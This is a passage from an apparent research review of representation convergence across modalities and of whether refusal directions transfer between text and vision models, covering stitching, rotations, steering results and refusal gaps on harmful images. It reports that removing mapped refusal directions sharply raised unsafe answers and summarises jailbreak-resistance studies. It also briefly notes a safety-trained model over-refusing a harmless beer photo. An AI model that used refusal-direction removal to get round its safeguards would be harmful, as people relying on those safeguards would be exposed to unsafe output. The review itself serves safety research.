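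The search for the best-scoring layers can interact with the correction, as it did for BLOOMZ. From the smallest model to the largest, the best raw CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384, while the threshold from shuffled captions rose from 0.135 to 0.184. Putting these averages into the formula gives corrected scores of 0.23 and 0.25, so most of the gain disappears. But the threshold mostly came from the language model's first layers, where chance agreement was highest, while the best real scores mostly came from its last layers. The correction was therefore mostly subtracting chance agreement in early layers from real scores in late ones. This mismatch doesn't explain LLaMA-1, where both came from late layers and the trend still reversed.

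Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. With only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, no trend in those families could reach statistical significance. The trends are also sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as whether to clip extreme values, as Huh and colleagues do. At the middle layer, BLOOMZ had a CKA trend of 0.70 and a neighbour trend of 0.84 with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it.

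According to Shi and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses spanning trees to argue that global structure does converge. These trees join all the items through the shortest possible set of links. When Shi and colleagues measured them, about 88% of the links that image and text models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but were not shown to match better in larger models. Most of the apparently global agreement was therefore agreement about nearest neighbours, which the one-neighbour score already measures.

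### The dispute over captions

Huh and colleagues expected stronger language models to keep moving closer to image encoders. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models, including many released since, in the original setting of 1,024 items. When strength was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models' agreement with the image encoder DINOv2 levelled off, and the earlier trend predicted it less accurately than a plain average would have. When strength was measured in two ways closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

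Herbst and colleagues, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), suspected that Wikipedia captions limit the measured agreement between language models and image encoders. These captions are short and often don't describe what is in the picture. A caption that gives only the name of a village provides a language model with little that an image encoder could match, however capable the model is. The researchers compared 21 language models with the image encoder DINOv3 on several datasets and correlated agreement with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

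On Wikipedia the correlation was 0.46, and on short machine-written captions it was 0.26, which could easily be chance. On DOCCI, a dataset of images with long, careful human descriptions, it was 0.66. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length while keeping the most important content, so length was not the main reason for the higher correlation. On a test of science questions the correlation was 0.73. On a test of school mathematics there was no significant correlation, which makes sense if the shared structure consists mostly of knowledge about the visible world.

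So the trend probably hasn't ended, and the poor captions had hidden part of it. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, which again measures only coarse agreement. Their result shows that more knowledgeable models agree better with vision models about broad similarities, but it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail. Koepke and colleagues had already tried richer captions for that purpose. Agreement improved up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then stalled well below the agreement between two image encoders.

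Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, approaches captions as a problem of measurement error. Five people who describe the same photograph will mention different things, and a language model's vector for any one caption reflects both the scene and that person's choices. Kutlu shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the observed CKA is a product:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

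Each reliability lies between 0 and 1 and measures how consistently a network represents different views of one scene. Suppose one language model has a corrected CKA of 0.50 and a text reliability of 0.70, and another has 0.40 and 0.95. With a single, perfectly reliable image per scene, the first scores 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 and the second 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. The second model scores higher, even though it agrees less with vision, because its representations change less with wording.

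Kutlu compared DINOv2 with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips, all with several captions each. On single captions, a small sentence encoder of 22 million parameters agreed with DINOv2 more than any 7-billion-parameter model did. After Kutlu corrected the scores, it fell behind the Pythia family on the video clips. The correction method also used two captions per clip to predict the agreement that averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions would give, with an average error of at most 0.004.

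Kutlu found that raw agreement fell as Pythia models got larger, largely because the bigger models were less consistent across captions. Shi and colleagues found that it rose with size in the same family on Wikipedia images. The studies used different data and settings, but their opposite trends are a poor basis for forecasts about larger models.

When researchers compare two language models, both read the same caption, so its quirks affect both in the same way and can raise their agreement. To avoid this, Kutlu recommends showing the two models different captions of the same scene. Koepke and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues judge image–text agreement against same-modality levels that lack this safeguard, so some of the gap may come from the shared inputs. It would be surprising if shared inputs explained a fall from 0.135 to 0.008 while same-modality pairs stayed above 0.35, but how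 much of the gap they explain is unknown.

### Sound and video

Koepke and colleagues repeated their enlargement test with a video encoder and an audio encoder, comparing each with the language model Gemma-2-9B on up to 100,000 captioned clips. As with images, agreement fell as the pool grew when the number of neighbours was small and fixed, but held steady when it was set to one per cent of the pool. Stronger language models agreed slightly better with video but no better with audio. The researchers suggest that audio captions are too terse to show an improvement, though they tested fewer models and smaller pools than for images.

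For video, Gröger and colleagues found more of a trend. After their correction, neighbour agreement rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video encoders. The smaller encoders seemed to limit agreement whichever language model they were paired with. CKA showed no trend, as with images.

Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026) compared 53 text, image and audio encoders in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, which provides the broadest evidence on audio. They argue that the training method affects agreement between encoders more than size does. Some encoders are trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of a photograph or two phrasings of a sentence. To do this well, an encoder must discard whatever the alterations change, such as framing or word choice, and what remains is more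 likely to be information that other modalities also capture. Mashiah and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two encoders that do this well enough must agree closely.

They also trained image and text encoders to do the task as well as possible or as badly as possible. Only the pair in which both did it well came to agree, and agreement in every other pairing ended up at chance level. For audio, they measured how well each of 24 text encoders handled rephrased sentences and how closely it agreed with 15 audio encoders. The rank correlations between the two measures were 0.92 and 0.80 on two sets of captioned recordings, whereas the correlations with model size were close to zero.

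The text encoders that agreed most with image and sound encoders had learned from altered sentences. Next-token predictors, which multimodal models usually use as backbones, agreed less. An adapter that feeds images or sound into such a backbone may therefore have to change their representations more than the best published scores suggest. The recordings in these tests were paired with descriptions of sounds rather than transcripts, so the results are a poor guide to how a model will treat spoken requests.

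### Kitchen knives and threats

Encoders that agree on broad categories may still not agree on distinctions that matter for safety, such as between a kitchen knife and a threat with a knife. This is an inference, since these studies measured agreement on Wikipedia images, everyday photographs and general recordings.

The steady one-per-cent score is not reassuring here, because one per cent of a pool of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours. That many could easily include every picture of a knife, threatening or not, so two networks could match perfectly at that scale and still distinguish threatening scenes from harmless ones in completely different ways.

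The low ten-neighbour score doesn't prove that safety behaviour will fail to carry over. Suppose two networks each represent 1,000 kitchen scenes and 1,000 threats. Both keep the two groups well apart but arrange the items within each group in unrelated ways. Their ten-neighbour score would be only about 0.01 (10/999), even though they agree perfectly on the only distinction that matters for refusal. The score is low because an item's nearest neighbours also depend on pose, lighting, wording and other details that a safety boundary can ignore.

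The unsettled question of whether encoders share global structure may matter for safety. A refusal direction is computed from averages over requests about topics such as weapons, fraud and drugs, so its usefulness across modalities probably depends on how the regions for these topics lie relative to one another. If networks converge only on which items are close together, a harmful picture might have the right neighbours while the direction that separates harmful from harmless pictures differs from the one found in text.

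Studies of particular visual distinctions are more relevant to the problem than average scores. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) tested how well text queries pick out images by a single visual property in seven encoders that link text and image representations. Average precision, which would be 1 for perfect retrieval, was 0.616. Broad linear corrections to the text representations, trained on captions that differed in one property, raised it to 0.682 or 0.716, depending on the type of map. So even encoders that link text and images can have trouble with individual distinctions, and improving their general alignment only partly fixes this.

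A direct test would use pairs of scenes that share an object and a setting but differ in whether they are harmful. For each harmful image, researchers could check whether its nearest neighbours in the image encoder's representation are mostly harmful too, whether the same holds for its caption in the text encoder's, and how often the two encoders sort the same pairs the same way. The captions would have to state what makes each scene harmful or harmless, since "a person with a knife" could describe either.

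## Moving a concept from one model into another with a single map

Agreement scores measure only how similarly two networks arrange items. For a safety behaviour to carry over, a vector from one network must also have the right effect in the other. Researchers test this by fitting a map between the two networks' activations, usually a single matrix, and checking how the second network responds to the mapped vectors.

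### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the basic experiment, model stitching, in 2015. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, set out how it usually works:

1. Freeze two trained networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Keep the early layers of one network (the source) and the later layers of the other (the receiver).
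3. Join them with a small trainable map. In a transformer, the map multiplies every token's vector by the same matrix and adds the same offset: T(h) = Mh + b.
4. Train only the map, on the receiver's own task, such as sorting photographs into ten classes.
5. Compare the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's.

If accuracy barely drops after stitching, researchers usually conclude that the two representations are functionally similar. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, and separately Csiszárik and colleagues, stitched networks that had learned the same task under different settings and lost very little accuracy. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues extended stitching across modalities with a linear map from a frozen image encoder into a frozen language model. The adapter that Lee and colleagues trained between an image encoder and GLM-5.2 was a much larger stitch of the same kind.

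### When a stitch works without shared features

Training the map on the task is a weakness because the stitched network can be accurate even when the map gives the receiver unusual inputs. Suppose the receiver answers "dog" whenever the first number in an activation is above 3, and its activations for real photographs of dogs are near (4, 1). A map that sends dogs to (40, −25) gets every dog right, even though the receiver never produces such an activation by itself.

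Balogh and Jelasity showed that this happens in practice. They trained ten small convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers on the same images and stitched each network to itself. Under any sensible measure, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Stitches trained on the task passed this check for only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers. They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the stitched activations from the real ones, even though the stitched networks were usually accurate.

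They recommend direct matching, which ignores the task and fits the map so that each mapped activation is as close as possible to the receiver's own activation for the same input:

minimise the average of ‖T(h_source(x)) − h_receiver(x)‖ over inputs x

Direct matching passed the self-comparison every time, and when it produced an accurate stitched network, the activations looked normal. A stitch trained on the task is still useful when it fails, because if even a freely trained map can't produce an input that works, the two representations differ in function.

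This criticism probably applies to multimodal models too, because developers usually train adapters to produce correct answers about images. Xu and colleagues explained missing refusals in much the same way, and the similarity term they added to training works like direct matching.

Stitching can also succeed when two networks rely on different information. Smith and colleagues (2025) successfully stitched together networks trained to use different visual cues for the same task. For example, one network might recognise threats by the weapon and another by the facial expression. If everyone with a weapon in the training photographs is also scowling, a map between the two networks will work well on similar photographs but fail on one of a smiling attacker.

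Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each ordinary image, they adjust random noise until the source represents it almost exactly as it represents the original, though the receiver may represent the two quite differently. They then train the map on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own responses as targets, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the receiver depends on something the source ignores, those targets are misleading and the stitched network performs badly. By this test, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies suggested.

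No map can restore a distinction that the source model has lost. This matters for refusal, which depends on distinctions such as the one between a cook and an attacker who both hold knives.

### The best-fitting rotation

A matrix that maps one list of 4,096 numbers to another has almost 17 million entries, so it can fit a modest number of examples even if the networks have little in common. Many researchers therefore allow only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. These maps preserve lengths and angles, so they can match two sets of activations well only if the sets already have nearly the same shape.

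Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let x_i and y_i be the two networks' vectors for item i, after subtracting each network's average. The task is to find the matrix R that minimises

Σ ‖R x_i − y_i‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I restricts R to rotations and reflections. To solve the problem, compute C = Σ y_i x_iᵀ and use a standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, to write C as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

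C = U S Vᵀ, which gives R = U Vᵀ

The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch S. Here is an example with two numbers per activation:

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| boat | (−1, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| lamp | (−1, −1) | (1, −2) |

Network B's vectors are network A's after a quarter turn and a doubling along the second axis. C has rows (0, −2) and (12, 0), so the stretch factors are 12 and 2. Replacing both with 1 gives R the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. R sends any vector (x, y) to (−y, x), including vectors not used in the fit. A refusal direction of (3, 4) in network A becomes (−4, 3) in network B. This is slightly wrong, since the exact counterpart is (−4, 6), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.94. An unrestricted linear map would also learn the doubling and give (−4, 6).

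*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that steering vectors and probes must be mapped differently when the map is unrestricted. A steering vector is a displacement, so it passes through the map from A to B. A probe is a set of weights that should give an input the same score in both networks, so it passes through the transpose of the map from B back to A. A probe with weights (3, 4) in network A becomes (−4, 1.5) in network B, which has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the steering vector (−4, 6). Under a pure rotation, the two rules give the same result. A researcher who used the steering rule for a probe might wrongly conclude that two models don't share a harm direction.

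Rotations can work very well between real text models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied language models each trained on a single language. Retrieving an item's counterpart in another model succeeded 0.2% of the time with no map and 88.7% of the time with one rotation. More flexible maps predicted the second model's activations more accurately for all 36 model pairs but were worse at retrieval, probably because they distorted angles.

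These maps all require examples that both networks have processed, but such paired data may not be essential. As Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings, the vectors that models assign to inputs, from one model to another without it. This is possible in principle because two sets of points with the same irregular shape fit onto each other in only one way. If this also worked between images and text, researchers could move a direction across modalities without collecting captions.

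### Changing the object a model reports seeing

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether models share the directions that affect their output. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee and colleagues had applied to Anthropic's Claude models. For each word t, it gives the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

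v_t = Jᵀ u_t

Here u_t is the vector the model uses to score word t after the last layer. The Jacobian J records how much each number in the last layer changes per small change to each number in the chosen layer, averaged over many texts. Suppose raising the first number in the chosen layer by 1 changes the last layer by (1, 0), and raising the second by 1 changes it by (2, 1). If u_dog is (1, 1), those changes raise the score for "dog" by 1 and 3 respectively, so v_dog = (1, 3).

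Murphy and Brostow first mapped these vectors between language models from different families. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" much more than that of "carburetor", so they compared the mapped vector's side effects with those of the receiving model's own vector. The correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best linear map at the middle layers. It was no better than zero when they shuffled the word pairs before fitting.

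They then mapped vectors from four language models into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Three of the four had learned only from text, and the fourth, Gemma-3-12B, is multimodal. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words that excluded the test objects. In one test they placed two photographs of a dog side by side and added the rotated vector for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" to one half of the image. Across 24 such pairs, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the steered half in 92% of tests. The figure was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own vector, 90% with a real photograph of the new object, and 0% with a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

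The vector seems to have both changed the model's perception of the image and pushed a word into its answer. When the researchers asked about attributes without naming the object, such as whether it had wheels, the steered model's answers matched the new object on 74% of the relevant questions, compared with 6% without steering. The steered model also named the new object for 26% of plain grey images.

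Some of the effect depends only on which words occur together in text. Murphy and Brostow repeated the whole-image test with GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector computed from co-occurrence counts. Qwen3-VL still named the new object 51% of the time, compared with 87% for rotated Jacobian-lens vectors.

The table compares this result with tests on SDXL, an image generator steered through its text encoders, and on image classifiers. The last two rows give the increase in the target's log-odds relative to the alternatives.

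| Test | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model steers image classifier | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier steers language model | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

The Qwen3-VL result concerns directions that change the output, not the activations that images normally cause. Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow compared how the two models arrange words. Jacobian-lens vectors in Qwen3-VL's image encoder correlated with those of language models at 0.33. The encoder's average activations for captioned images correlated with language-model activations at only 0.07, within the range expected by chance. Cluttered photographs explain some of this gap, since rotations fitted on activations worked better with clean pictures of single objects. The result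 is evidence that text-derived vectors can control how a model describes an image. It is weaker evidence that a harmful image will trigger a refusal without an added vector, because that depends on the image's own activations.

### Image classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, so either could have picked up the shared structure from captions. To remove that possibility, Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. The classifiers never processed the class names. The researchers used the names only to match classes with words in a language model. They tested each rotation on 120 classes not used to fit it.

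Mapped vectors had the intended effect in both directions for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model. But they were much weaker than the receiver's own vectors, with 23% of the strength from language model to classifier and 20% in reverse. These percentages compare changes in log-odds, so they understate the difference in odds. For example, an increase of 3.1 is 23% of an increase of 13.5, but it multiplies the odds by about 22, compared with more than 700,000 for the larger increase.

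The effect was also imprecise. About two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog would mostly favour dogs in general. The remaining 0.96 was specific to the target, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The target rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. This resembles the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found. A safety boundary between similar scenes would need the weaker, target-specific part of the signal.

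Language may also have influenced these classifiers indirectly. Their 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database of English words, so people had already decided which differences between photographs mattered. The experiment rules out learning from captions, but the classifiers and the language models both learned from human categories.

The method failed for self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to 14 encoders from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families and compared their Jacobian-lens vectors with those of language models. The neighbour score was 0.140, below the 0.174 they got after replacing the encoders' trained layers with random ones. The encoders' activations did agree with those of language models, with a score of 0.215. So two networks can represent objects similarly without sharing the directions that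 lead to naming them.

CLIP and SigLIP2, which are trained on captions, lost most of their agreement with language models once the researchers statistically removed the text half's contribution. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a network's output directions align only if it is trained through to a meaningful output, such as a word or a class. V-JEPA 2 is a partial exception. Its video encoder is self-supervised, but after Meta trained a small attention-based classifier on top, single rotations mapped actions between it and other video classifiers. That test didn't involve a language model.

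The way transformers normalise activations partly explains why a rotation is enough to move a concept from one model into another. Before a layer reads an activation, it rescales it to a fixed length. If someone stretched the space along one axis, this rescaling would change different activations by different amounts, and no linear adjustment to the layer could undo the distortion. A rotation doesn't cause this problem. The angles inside each network are therefore a real property of how it works, so it makes sense to compare them. But this doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that convergence itself is the reason.

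### Mapping refusal and harm directions

Success with nouns doesn't show that refusal would transfer the same way, because an elephant vector changes the name of an object, while refusal is a disposition to treat a whole request differently. Murphy and Brostow's closest evidence concerns character traits in four instruction-tuned language models. They fitted rotations on 6,000 ordinary words, excluding words for the traits, and used them to carry trait vectors from one model to another. Every trait they could test moved in the right direction. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval 38–78%). A map fitted without words for a disposition can therefore still transfer it, at least between models that process text.

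Several groups have mapped refusal directions from one model to another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal-related vector moved between two sizes of Gemma 2 had the same effect as the receiving model's own vector. Both models belong to the same family, so this is a fairly easy case for transfer.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried a harder transfer, using a rotation to carry refusal directions from transformers into Falcon-Mamba, a language model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. When they removed the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba, the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, about the same as when they removed the model's own direction (41.5%). When they removed a random direction carried through the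 same kind of map, the share was 9.0%. The gap between the rotated and random directions was smaller in RWKV-6, which also works without attention. Removing the rotated direction raised unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random one raised them to 32.3%.

Bosco and Srinivasan's maps may have lined up the two models' refusal directions even if the models shared little else. They fitted the maps on harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between the two groups was probably one of the largest patterns in the data. A rotation can turn any single direction to point along any other. This weakens their argument that the models must share a refusal direction because a rotation can't create one that isn't already there. The mapped harm probe did fail when the maps were fitted on mismatched prompts, but mismatching can also scramble which prompts are harmful, so this control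 doesn't show that the models share more than that one direction. A better control left out one category of harm at a time. The mapped probe's accuracy on the missing category closely followed that of the receiver's own probe, which suggests that the models share more than one overall distinction between harmful and harmless.

Poppi and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their maps on 27,000 harmless texts. They computed a safety direction in a language model from pairs of descriptions that differed in one unsafe detail, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. They then mapped the direction into the text encoders of image generators and measured how often prompts from a standard test set led to unsafe images.

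| Image generator | No steering | Random direction | Own direction | Rotated from Llama 3.1 | Linear map from Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% |

The results for the two Flux models are the most convincing, because a random direction had almost no effect. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction prevented over two-fifths of unsafe images, so any strong disturbance seems to help. The rotated direction's near-perfect score on Z-Image-Turbo also came with a large loss of quality. A standard measure of how far generated images differ from a reference set rose from 31.7 to 73.5, but only to 42.1 with the generator's own direction. The linear map did less damage and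 gave results close to those of the generators' own directions, so it is the better evidence of transfer.

A map can also shrink or enlarge the vectors it carries, which makes the strength of a mapped direction harder to set. Poppi and colleagues set it from the typical size of activations on harmless text, and steering was weaker and less stable without this correction. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) fits its maps without refusal data, but it also reports a version that chooses the strength based on the mapped direction's results on harmful prompts, which requires some safety data for the new model.

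None of these experiments transfers the concept of refusal or harm from a text model into a network trained on images. Poppi and colleagues describe their source and target as differing in modality, but they steer encoders that process text, and only the output is an image or video. Their direction also replaces unsafe content with safer content instead of producing a refusal. There is therefore good evidence that separately trained models can share safety directions within text and object names between text and images. Evidence is missing for transferring safety directions from text to images, which matters most here.

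Even within text, models that share a refusal direction may not refuse the same requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often 150 small language models failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful prompts written to get past safety training. These failure rates correlated at 0.984 for two models that shared an initial training run and differed only in the order of their later training examples. For models from separate runs on the same data, with the same safety training, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. Which prompts get through therefore depends partly on chance differences between training runs, and a map that carries over the average difference between refused and answered requests may not carry over those details. A developer who moved a refusal direction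 into a new model would still need to test that model on individual requests.

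## Why a model refuses a harmful request in text and answers it with an image

Within a single multimodal model, refusal needs no map to carry over from text to images, but it often fails to cover images. Researchers have tested this in two settings, leaving aside requests that become harmful only when image and text combine. In the first, the picture contains the harmful content and the written request is neutral, so a model that complies may have represented the picture poorly. In the second, the written request is harmful and the picture only accompanies it. A poor representation of the picture can't explain why a model answers a harmful written request that it would have refused without the picture.

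### The same content as a caption and as a picture

The earlier comparison of gun pictures and captions in Qwen-VL-Chat was part of a larger test by Xu and colleagues. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, had a vision-language model write the captions, and had another language model judge whether each response was toxic. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which two other multimodal models and the language model that LLaVA-1.6 is built on avoided a toxic response.

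| Content | Language model alone, caption | LLaVA-1.6, caption | LLaVA-1.6, image | InstructBLIP, caption | InstructBLIP, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.46 | 51.94 | 1.95 | 39.27 | 0.75 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 43.06 | 1.22 | 30.60 | 0.23 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 32.03 | 0.25 | 21.05 | 0.00 |
| Blood | 12.31 | 11.72 | 0.56 | 7.11 | 0.12 |

Adding vision to the language model barely changed its behaviour on captions, so the training had preserved text safety without extending it to images. Starting from a language model with extra safety training helped only a little. The multimodal model that Xu and colleagues built this way still resisted only 3–11% of the images, depending on the category.

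The task was again only to describe the scene. One of the paper's examples of a successful defence is a refusal to describe a young man drinking beer. The captions may also have made the objectionable part of a scene more prominent than it was in the picture.

### How newer models compare

Current open models still have this gap, but its size varies greatly. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on 472 harmful intents. Each intent appeared as a written request, as the same request accompanied by a picture, and as a harmful picture with a neutral request that took its meaning from the picture. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of six models refused.

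| Model | Harmful text only | Harmful text and harmful picture | Neutral text and harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 |

When only the picture contained the harmful content, Gemma-4-31B refused about 5 percentage points less often than it did for text alone, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 69 points less often. Li and colleagues class both as natively multimodal, so training on images from an early stage evidently doesn't guarantee a small gap. The underlying model doesn't determine the size of the gap by itself either, since the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differ by more than 40 points on harmful pictures.

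All ten models refused more often, between 62% and 100% of the time, when the picture contained the harmful intent in written words. This suggests that refusal carries over more easily when a model can extract text from the image. But the intent is also more explicit in words than in a picture, so modality may not explain the whole difference.

The higher refusal rates in newer models do not necessarily reflect better transfer from text, because some developers may have added safety training on images. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In each model, they found between 48 and 130 individual neurons (single numbers computed within a layer) that drive the refusal of harmful text. When they fixed each neuron at its average value for harmless requests, refusal of harmful pictures with neutral text fell by 20 points on average. It fell in every model except GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking,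 which had rarely refused such pictures to begin with.

The same search on pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and fixing those had no consistent effect on new images. So when these models refuse a picture, they rely partly on components that also produce refusal in text. This supports the common-backbone view but doesn't show how pictures came to activate those components. Safety training on images could have taught the models to use them.

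Commercial models show a smaller difference in a test with human raters. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, wrote 363 pairs of adversarial prompts, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 26% of the text-only prompts and 27% of those with images. The corresponding rates were 20% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 60% and 50% for Mistral's Pixtral Large. But in 211 of the pairs, the image was harmless and the harm was in the text. The near-equal rates for GPT-5 and Claude are therefore better evidence of whether an accompanying image weakens refusal than of whether these models refuse harmful pictures.

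### Where refusal starts

To explain their result, Xu and colleagues first looked for the layers at which a model begins to refuse harmful text. They took the activation at each layer and converted it into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated how much each word's probability had changed since the previous layer:

change at layer j = log [ P_j(word) / P_{j−1}(word) ]

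Suppose the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.02 between layers 14 and 15, while that of "the" rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Their log probabilities rise by log 20 ≈ 3.0 and log 1.2 ≈ 0.2. If no other word's log probability rises by more than that of "sorry", refusal starts at layer 15.

The layers the researchers identified were also where the model attended most to the harmful words in the caption. When they blocked attention to those words, five layers at a time, refusal fell most at these same layers. However, the prompt told the model to begin with "Sorry" if the input was toxic, so these layers may be where the model carries out that instruction, and it could have judged the content earlier.

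At the same layers, activations for an image and its caption were less similar than CLIP's representations of the same pair. This is part of the paper's evidence that the refusal layers do not detect harm in images. The comparison with CLIP is not very informative, because CLIP, unlike the language model, was trained to maximise this similarity.

In a more useful test, the researchers changed the activations by adding the average activation of the caption's tokens to every image token, again five layers at a time. The models then resisted many more of the harmful images, and the improvement was largest at the layers where refusal starts. This shows that those layers can produce a refusal while the model is processing an image. It doesn't show that distance from text was the original problem, because the caption's activation also carries information about what the caption says. Adding activations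 from a harmless caption would be a useful control, since it would bring the image closer to text in general without supplying evidence of harm.

### Training that brings images closer to text

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to reduce the distance. Their method, text-guided alignment, gives the model each training image together with a related text that a search system has retrieved. A separate caption describes what the image shows. At every layer, the training objective includes

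loss = −cos(I, C) + log [ 1 + exp( cos(R, C) − cos(I, C) ) ]

where I, C and R are the average activations for the image, its caption and the retrieved text. The first term is the similarity reward mentioned earlier. The second adds a penalty that grows when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. Suppose the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.6 to the caption. If the image's similarity is 0.3, the loss is −0.3 + log(1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.55. If training raises it to 0.8, the loss falls to about −0.20.

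The resulting model resisted 31% of gun images, compared with 2% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. Averaged over the seven categories, the rate rose from just under 1% to 21%. The language model alone resisted 34% of captions, so the rate for images was about three-fifths of the rate for text. Scores on general vision tests hardly changed, so the model probably wasn't refusing indiscriminately. However, it was this model that refused to describe the man with a beer, which most users would call over-refusal.

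The method used no safety training on images, but the safety gain may not come entirely from better-aligned activations. The pool of about 1.16 million retrievable texts included 5,000 toxic ones, and the full method also retrieves a text when the model is in use. A retrieved text about guns could prompt a refusal by itself. However, giving retrieved texts to an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 did not make it significantly safer, and even without them the newly trained model was safer than LLaVA-1.5.

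*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice et al., 2025) compared five older vision-language models and found that those with a larger gap between image and text activations tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 when the gap was measured in the finished models and 0.78 when it was measured after the initial training of the adapter. With only five models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

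Their training experiment is better evidence. While training the adapter, they penalised the average squared distance between every image token and every text token in each image-text pair. In LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts by up to 16.3%, without using safety data or reducing the model's general ability.

Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as fine-grained matching, but the average splits exactly into three parts:

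average of ‖v − t‖² = ‖v̄ − t̄‖² + spread of the image tokens + spread of the text tokens

Here v and t are individual image and text tokens, v̄ and t̄ are their averages, and each spread is the average squared distance of the tokens from their own average. The sum doesn't match particular parts of the image with particular words, so the penalty can only pull the averages together or make the image tokens less varied. It still made models safer, which suggests that at least part of the problem is a displacement that images share.

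### The shift that any image causes

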